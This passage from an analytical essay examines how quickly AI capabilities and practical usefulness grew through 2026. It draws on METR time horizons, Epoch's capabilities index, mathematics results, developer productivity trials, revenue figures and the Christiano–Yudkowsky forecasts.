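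To turn the results into a horizon, METR assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. If that amount is 0.6 and a model finishes half of all one-hour tasks, it should finish 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a 50% time horizon of four minutes. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now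 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

| Estimate | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, all models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR (2026) published the first two estimates, using an enlarged set of 228 tasks, and Faisal relays the third. Growth has sped up, but without any jumps like those in AI Impacts' list. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

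With Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from five hours to 12 in ten weeks, well ahead of the trend. At the long-run rate, that rise would have taken about eight months, so the discontinuity was nearly six months. AI Impacts' threshold is a discontinuity of ten years, which would have multiplied the horizon by about 390,000.

These numbers are very uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set of tasks. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

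### What the horizons leave out

METR's choices of method affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. In early 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which shortened some recent horizons by up to 20%. There is more doubt about how long the tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, although they leave out failed attempts and are sometimes guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in these times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by half, all the horizons would be too long by half, but they would still double just as often.

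The trend would be wrong if the errors grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but question whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. They fitted a flexible curve to the same data instead of assuming a straight line. For tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes, the time needed hardly predicts how difficult the task is for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly from three to 30 minutes without the model becoming much more capable.

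*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programs through which many software engineers use them. It argues that these programs, more than better models, produced much of the practical gain in 2025. METR can now choose to test models in either program. If the criticism was right about 2025, engineers experienced a sharper improvement that year than METR's chart shows.

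METR's tasks are also weighted toward work that a program can check, which is the easiest kind to train models on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

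### One index from many tests

Epoch AI draws on a wider range of tests. Its Capabilities Index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. A model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the test's difficulty, and the method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, because a chain of models in between links their scores. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

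Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures: this index, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well it predicted later ones. Progress sped up on the first three measures. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for models trained to reason before answering. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before the change.

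In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index grew six points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models also started higher, at 137.3 compared with about 132.6 for the older kind. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older models' rate.

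The nine-month gap is tiny by AI Impacts' standard, but that standard suits fields with long records. Ten years of progress at the old rate would be over 60 points, but the best score rose by only 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The change of slope also matters more than the gap, because after two years the steeper line has added 16 more points than the old one would have.

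Progress at the frontier has also paused. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for a record time. On the September figures, its lead lasted 50 weeks, until Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. During that year, a customer who wanted the best available model gained little by waiting.

### A single test can move much faster

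FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A score can rise this quickly without any jump in ability. On Epoch's kind of scale, a model gets almost nothing right when its ability is far below the test's difficulty, and almost everything right when its ability is far above it. A rise from 5% to 97.6% is a rise in the log-odds of success from −2.9 to 3.7. If the log-odds had risen at a constant rate over the 14 months, the scores would have been as follows.

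| Months after July 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

Scores would have risen by about 30 points in each of the two middle quarters and by less than four points in the last two months. These are not the actual scores for each month, but they show that scores on a test can change quickly while an index of the same progress rises steadily. Tier 4 was moving from almost impossible to almost solved while the index rose by around a point a month. That change would take longer on a test whose problems vary more in difficulty.

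### How quickly does AI pass through the human range?

The human range on a task runs from what an ordinary person can do to what the best specialist can do. Machines took decades to cross it in chess. The program Mac Hack played at the level of a modest club player in a human tournament in 1967, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

AI systems improved much faster at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier. The bots of 2025 were already well within the range of human ability, so the comparison covers only the upper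 part of that range. Still, a company that hired professional forecasters in early 2025 had perhaps a year before a team of bots could match them.

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI system would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put it at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold.

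Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better, though both men had thought the result unlikely. He gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, if this were the only evidence. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and neither system solved it in 2025.

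The bet was about how soon a system would win gold, and an early result can still follow gradual progress. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the Olympiad, one point short of that year's gold threshold. They needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days to solve some of them, while the 2025 systems worked from the ordinary text within the contest's time limit. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks. A slightly worse version came a year before the gold medal, as Christiano's general rule predicts, but he had underestimated how soon both would arrive.

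When machines pass quickly through the human range on a task, there is little time in which they are good enough to help specialists but not good enough to replace them. We can infer less from that speed about how useful the machines were below that range. A bot that forecasts worse than a professional may still be worth using if it costs a few pence a question and the professional costs hundreds of pounds.

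### Releases above the trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment. If that is right, the gain over the trend came from spending more on known methods, and anyone who knew the budget might have expected some of it.

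Capabilities at Anthropic have also been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, according to METR's findings as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought that AI systems' own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

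Only a chart of index scores remained public, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew it in several ways. The points fit a single change of slope, but they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The two readings imply different forecasts for the next model, because moving to a larger size class raises scores once, while a steeper slope continues.

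### Averages and fitted lines

An average score over many tasks looks smoother than the score on any one of them. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and each goes from impossible to solved overnight. If the dates they are solved are spread evenly over five years, the average rises by one percentage point about every 18 days. A customer who needs only the 60th task to be solved would get no use from the system until it solved that task, three years in.

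In METR's results, a model often succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw at the predicted success rate. So a 50% horizon largely describes a model that can do some tasks of that length and can't do others, rather than one that fails at random half the time.

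The smooth average is still informative because averaging hides jumps only if they happen at different times. If all 100 tasks had depended on the same missing part, the average would have jumped when that part arrived. Reasoning models are the closest thing in the record to such a shared advance, and their arrival raised Epoch's index by the equivalent of months of progress rather than decades. This is fairly strong evidence that no single missing part held back most of the abilities that researchers test.

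A steady rise in benchmark scores is weaker evidence about abilities the benchmarks seldom test. Designers avoid tasks on which every model scores zero, since these can't distinguish between models. But if every model lacked some component of general intelligence, they would all score zero on tasks that required it. An average can also hide a low score. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale while setting a record on Epoch AI's index. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, although the index had been rising steadily for years.

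The choice of curve can hide a jump as well. Suppose a model's scores on six successive dates are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20. The best straight line through them rises by about 2.6 points each time, and someone who saw only the line would miss the doubling in the middle. A fitted curve can also show a jump that isn't in the data. Suppose a score is the square of the year, so it rises smoothly from 1 in year one to 121 in year 11. If a researcher fits one straight line to the first eight years and another to the last three, the lines will be about nine points apart midway between years eight and nine.

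Epoch AI's results changed with its method. An earlier analysis looked for a single change of slope and placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The later one separated models by type and found both a jump and a steeper slope in September 2024. In the April 2026 report, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well when each measure was considered separately. The acceleration seems real, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it began with a jump.

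### From a smooth curve to useful work

When capability grows smoothly, a payoff threshold is easier to foresee but just as sharp. The range of the village's boats grew 20% every year, including the year they reached the island. A forecaster who knows both the trend and the level a customer needs can estimate when systems will reach that level, but Epoch's index and METR's horizons measure only the trend.

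The level needed is often much higher than the published figure suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of roughly ten minutes. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the horizons from Epoch's index instead of measuring them. Part may also come from staff giving models tasks that nobody could have done. But a gap this large probably also reflects the difference between tidy test problems and real projects, which depend on knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

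In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar shortfall when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them led its index. A model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee time, so this result is stronger evidence that the models can't replace employees than that they can't help them.

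Reliability accounts for another part of the difference. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, but the earlier example gives a rough idea. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about eight hours and a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a customer who needed 99% reliability on week-long tasks would have to wait another two years and four months.

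## How useful have the intermediate systems been?

In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about how AI would develop, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". He expected them to speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky replied that Codex, an OpenAI model that turned English descriptions into code, had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. He expected more jumps, and thought the best coding assistant on the market before Codex had not been useful. Christiano agreed about the earlier assistant, but said Codex wasn't useful yet either.

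### From Codex to coding agents

Codex solved 29% of a set of short programming problems on its first attempt. GitHub Copilot used a version of it to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed. By 2025 programmers were using agents, which can read a whole project, edit many files, run the tests and try again.

Christiano guessed that Codex's income would quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and many programmers adopted it. They discussed a bet on whether income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but did not agree on how to measure jumpiness.

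Even starting from $10 million in 2021, revenue that doubled every year would have reached only $160 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue six months after its general release. Christiano was right that coding tools would improve through many paid versions, but he greatly underestimated how fast their revenue would grow.

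Early experiments found that even Copilot saved time. In 2023 Peng and colleagues, from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, asked 95 programmers to write a small web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. Later trials with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies found that Copilot users completed about 26% more tasks. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. A count of completed tasks can also rise just because people divide their work into smaller pieces.

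### METR's trials

METR tested whether AI helped experienced programmers with their own work. It recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

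METR (2025) worried that people would conclude from this that AI tools were useless, especially since AI systems had completed tasks in its own tests that take people an hour or two. Both results can be true, because these developers had worked on their projects for years and had more knowledge of the code than any model. A newcomer might have benefited from the same tools.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, reports a 6% speedup for the whole sample, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on context.

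METR considers these figures unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would save 90% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the trial will show a 5% saving, although AI would save about 30% across all ten.

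Developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence than it seems. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals, and developers in the first trial had felt faster with AI when they were slower. METR still thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

### Rewriting large programs

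During 2026 some engineers used agents for work that they would hardly have attempted before. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

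If that team had employed six engineers for 18 months at $250,000 a year each, the old method would have cost $2.25 million. The new one cost about $193,000, counting the AI bill and three and a half months of one engineer's pay but not the rest of the team's help. Even if the engineer's estimate was three times too high, the saving would be large.

These are favourable cases. Anthropic owns Bun, and a rewrite is unusually easy to check because the new program can be compared with the old one, whereas a new product has no existing version to compare it with.

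AI has also become useful for making better AI. In 2021 Christiano described a milestone at which people and AI systems together make AI progress twice as fast as people would alone. Anthropic may be close to this milestone, since METR found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the increase. That would mean AI had raised the pace about 1.8-fold.

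Christiano meant the whole field, however, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4-fold when it includes other companies' models.

### Revenue

Customers' spending is a rough measure of what they think AI is worth. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

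| Quarter | Revenue (billions) |
|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 |
| First, 2026 | about $4.7 |
| Second, 2026 | about $11.6 |
| Third, 2026 | $17 |

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 84% a quarter between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its growth in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest, would have taken about four and a half months instead of three. That put Anthropic only about six weeks ahead of its earlier trend.

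Revenue can overstate usefulness, because companies pay for experiments that fail and a developer can gain customers by taking them from rivals. It can also understate usefulness. If the price of a task falls tenfold and customers buy five times as many, revenue halves even though customers are getting more done. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, so customers were paying nearly the full cost of running the company.

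### Tests of paid work

Researchers have tried to measure usefulness more directly by giving AI systems tasks from paid work. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched or beat the professional less than 15% of the time. When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did so just under half the time, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

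The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human reviewers decide whether a client would accept the result. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably.

The gap between nearly half and 2.5% in the same autumn shows how much a score depends on the work tested. A GDPval task is a well-specified piece of work, often a document. A freelance project may need several files that fit together, and one bad drawing can make the whole delivery unacceptable.

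Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, up from the previous record of 4.17%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, roughly twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200 for a project, about the median price on the index. The client first tries an AI system, spending $40 on the attempt and the time to check it, and hires the freelancer if the result is unacceptable.

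| System | Acceptable projects | Client's average gain per project |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | −$35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | −$8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $43 |

Trying the AI system wastes money if its success rate is below 20%. Above that, each additional percentage point saves the client another $2. The threshold is less sharp in practice because a client can reject a terrible drawing at a glance and give the AI system only the kinds of project it does well.

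In log-odds, the score rose fairly steadily, by about 0.25 a month from October 2025 to July 2026 and 0.30 a month from then until November. But most of the first increase came with a single model, so the record score changed little for months and then rose sharply.

Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs AI will remove, because the index covers a limited selection of projects and leaves out most of what employment involves. Clients are still hiring people to work with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it fits the O-ring model, in which automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable.

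### Productivity and world output

The gains are much harder to see in economic statistics. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, describes an international survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. They reported almost no net effect on employment.

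A gain of 0.2 percentage points a year makes workers about 0.6% more productive after three years. An average American worker produces a little over $180,000 a year, so the gain would be about $1,100 per worker. American firms in the survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. If these rough figures are right, the average firm has not yet recovered its costs, though some of the spending is for systems that will pay off later. Another 0.6 points would make the gain about equal to the spending.

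The benefits are also uneven. Orrell cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest American technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500. Slok also found no acceleration in productivity across the economy. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that American unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025.

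World output is still growing by around 3% a year, far below the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling would require. But AI is too small a part of the economy to affect that rate much, since Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales are $68 billion, or about 0.06% of world output.

### Hurricanes and theorems

Hurricane forecasts were useful long before AI improved them. The US National Hurricane Center's average error in predicting a storm's position one to three days ahead fell by roughly 70% between 1990 and the early 2020s. The centre has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are now on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026). Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the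 model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths early in the 2026 season were up to 30% better than the official ones.

By a common rule of thumb, weather forecasts gain about one day of range every decade. An extra day is therefore a big advance for the field, but for an emergency planner it improves a forecast that was already valuable. Suppose a storm forecast has an average error of 300 km, and a planner prepares that much coast on either side of the predicted landfall. Cutting the error by 30% reduces the stretch from 600 km to 420 km. A 10% cut would still be useful, reducing it to 540 km.

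Progress on open problems in mathematics has been very different. The curators of a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős reclassified 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), though mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in one day. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed.

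One reason for the suddenness is that a problem counts as resolved only when somebody has a complete proof or disproof. A forecast becomes more useful as it gets more accurate, but a proof with a gap nobody can fill leaves the problem open.

Another reason is that mathematicians have already removed the problems they could solve from the list, so a system slightly worse than they are may solve almost none of the rest. Suppose mathematicians can solve every problem with a difficulty below 100, and the open ones are spread evenly from 100 to 150. An AI system starts with an ability of 60 and gains 20 points a year. Although its ability rises steadily, it solves no open problems for two years, then 40% of them by the end of the third year and 80% by the end of the fourth.

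Cheap computing makes the change more abrupt, because developers can try thousands of problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. It fully solved 63% of those 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

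In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Around the same time, a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI noted that AI had solved only three of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's list of open problems. Even a 6% success rate is enough to change a field where each success is a new theorem.

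AI systems were useful to mathematicians before the burst of famous results. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) recalls language models as toys in 2024, sometimes useful by early autumn 2025, and astonishing by early 2026. The change was quick, but it began most of a year before those results.

Although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, dynomight estimates a productivity gain of only about 50%. Choosing what to prove and explaining it clearly still take time. A mathematician would get a 50% gain if AI removed a third of the work and left the rest unchanged.

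The most celebrated results have had little practical use so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. Cryptography is an exception, because finding a weakness can have immediate consequences. In July, one of Anthropic's models found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

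### Impressive or useful?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late had predicted.

Patel's explanation was that jobs are full of small tasks that differ between workplaces. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel replied that it isn't worth training one model for the way her laboratory prepares slides and another for the next small task, when a person can learn both.

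He rejected the common excuse that companies adopt new technology slowly. Companies hire people all the time, and a model as capable as a person would be easier to bring in because it could read all of a firm's documents in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of that. The share was closer to a thousandth, still very small, since OpenAI alone took in about $13 billion in 2025.

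In the year since, usefulness has risen much faster than Patel's description suggests. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, while the time horizons METR measures were growing about tenfold a year. The two scales aren't equivalent, but there is no sign that revenue lagged behind capability. Patel expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. Anthropic alone would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion if its revenue grew by another 47% in the fourth quarter of 2026.

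Patel was right that there was a gap, and much of it remains. The models that proved the most famous theorems have done little for most firms' productivity, and when Epoch AI tested models on its own work, none met the standard for an employee. But his claim about the rate of progress fits 2025 better than 2026.

### Whose predictions did better?

Christiano's general prediction has done well in programming. People paid for a long series of imperfect tools, each more useful than the last, long before any could replace a programmer. Goertzel's prediction of a late jump has done badly, since language models earned billions of dollars while they still lacked long-term memory.

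Yudkowsky's view fit progress in mathematics better than Christiano's did. Christiano had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and said that Yudkowsky's view implied quick jumps to superhuman ability. In 16 months, AI went from matching the best school students in mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano had also said that Yudkowsky should expect some applications to go from no value to massive value, but the new theorems have not yet earned much money.

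Revenue from coding tools can't settle the argument, because neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky was specific enough about them. Christiano's estimate that revenue would double each year was far too low, but Yudkowsky allowed for anything from stagnation to a massive leap. Yudkowsky also said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI was a big deal without being generally intelligent. He imagined self-driving cars and a "super Codex" in that world, so useful intermediate systems don't refute him.

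Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one sign to look for. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky accepted that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. This has not happened yet, and Yudkowsky thought it probably never would.

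## What could still make usefulness jump?

AI systems have been useful for years without reaching general intelligence, but their usefulness could still jump before they do. Developers might add an ability that current systems lack. Researchers might find a different kind of AI that overtakes language models almost as soon as it works. Or AI might speed up AI research so much that several years of progress happens within months.

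### Learning on the job

Patel worries about the lack of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do. Most AI systems lack it, although some can save notes for later sessions.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a newsletter article from early 2026, describes the main technical obstacle. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections, and developers freeze these when they release a model. If they later train it on new material alone, the changes tend to overwrite older knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original weights frozen and training a small set of extra ones. The article suggests that these additions can correct what the network already knows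 but can't teach it an entirely different subject.

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts and picking out clips. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good suggestions after he rewrote them. The model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended, so he still hired a person to rewrite his transcripts. He compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

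Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He thought solving continual learning would bring a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models, partly because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. This resembles the missing-gear argument, except that Patel expected plenty of warning. Companies gain by releasing new abilities quickly, so he predicted they would release a "broken early version" before anything that learned like a person. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do.

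A broken early version of an AI system could be worth a lot. Suppose an editor needs 45 minutes to do a job by hand, or 40 minutes to check and correct the system's attempt. If the system learns from the corrections, that 40 minutes falls by a fixed percentage after each job.

| Fall in checking time after each job | Average time saved per job over 100 jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 20 minutes |
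| 3% | 32 minutes |
| 10% | 41 minutes |

The slowest learner quadruples the saving, and learning ten times as fast only doubles it again, so most of the proportional gain would come with the slowest learner. But the editor would not notice it right away, because that learner saves only about seven minutes a job over the first ten jobs.

Customers may still see AI's usefulness jump on particular tasks. Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, wrote that once the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make AI do something, that task is done. These jumps would come at different times for different tasks and customers, so overall usefulness would rise more smoothly.

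### Patel's change of view

In December 2025 Patel explained why he expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers have been improving it since. Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

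He also doubted that the first company to make progress would dominate the market. Rivals could try the new feature, work out how it worked and copy it. Learning from use would probably also have diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand would learn less. Suppose that deploying ten times as many copies cuts their error rate by 20%. A company with twice as many copies as its rival would then have an error rate only about 6% lower.

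*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) predicts that continual learning would give the leading company a much larger advantage. The best model would attract the most users and the most complicated work, and would learn the most from them, so "the returns to being ahead in the AI race accelerate". Customers would also find it hard to leave, because changing models would be like replacing an employee who has months of experience in the firm with a new intern.

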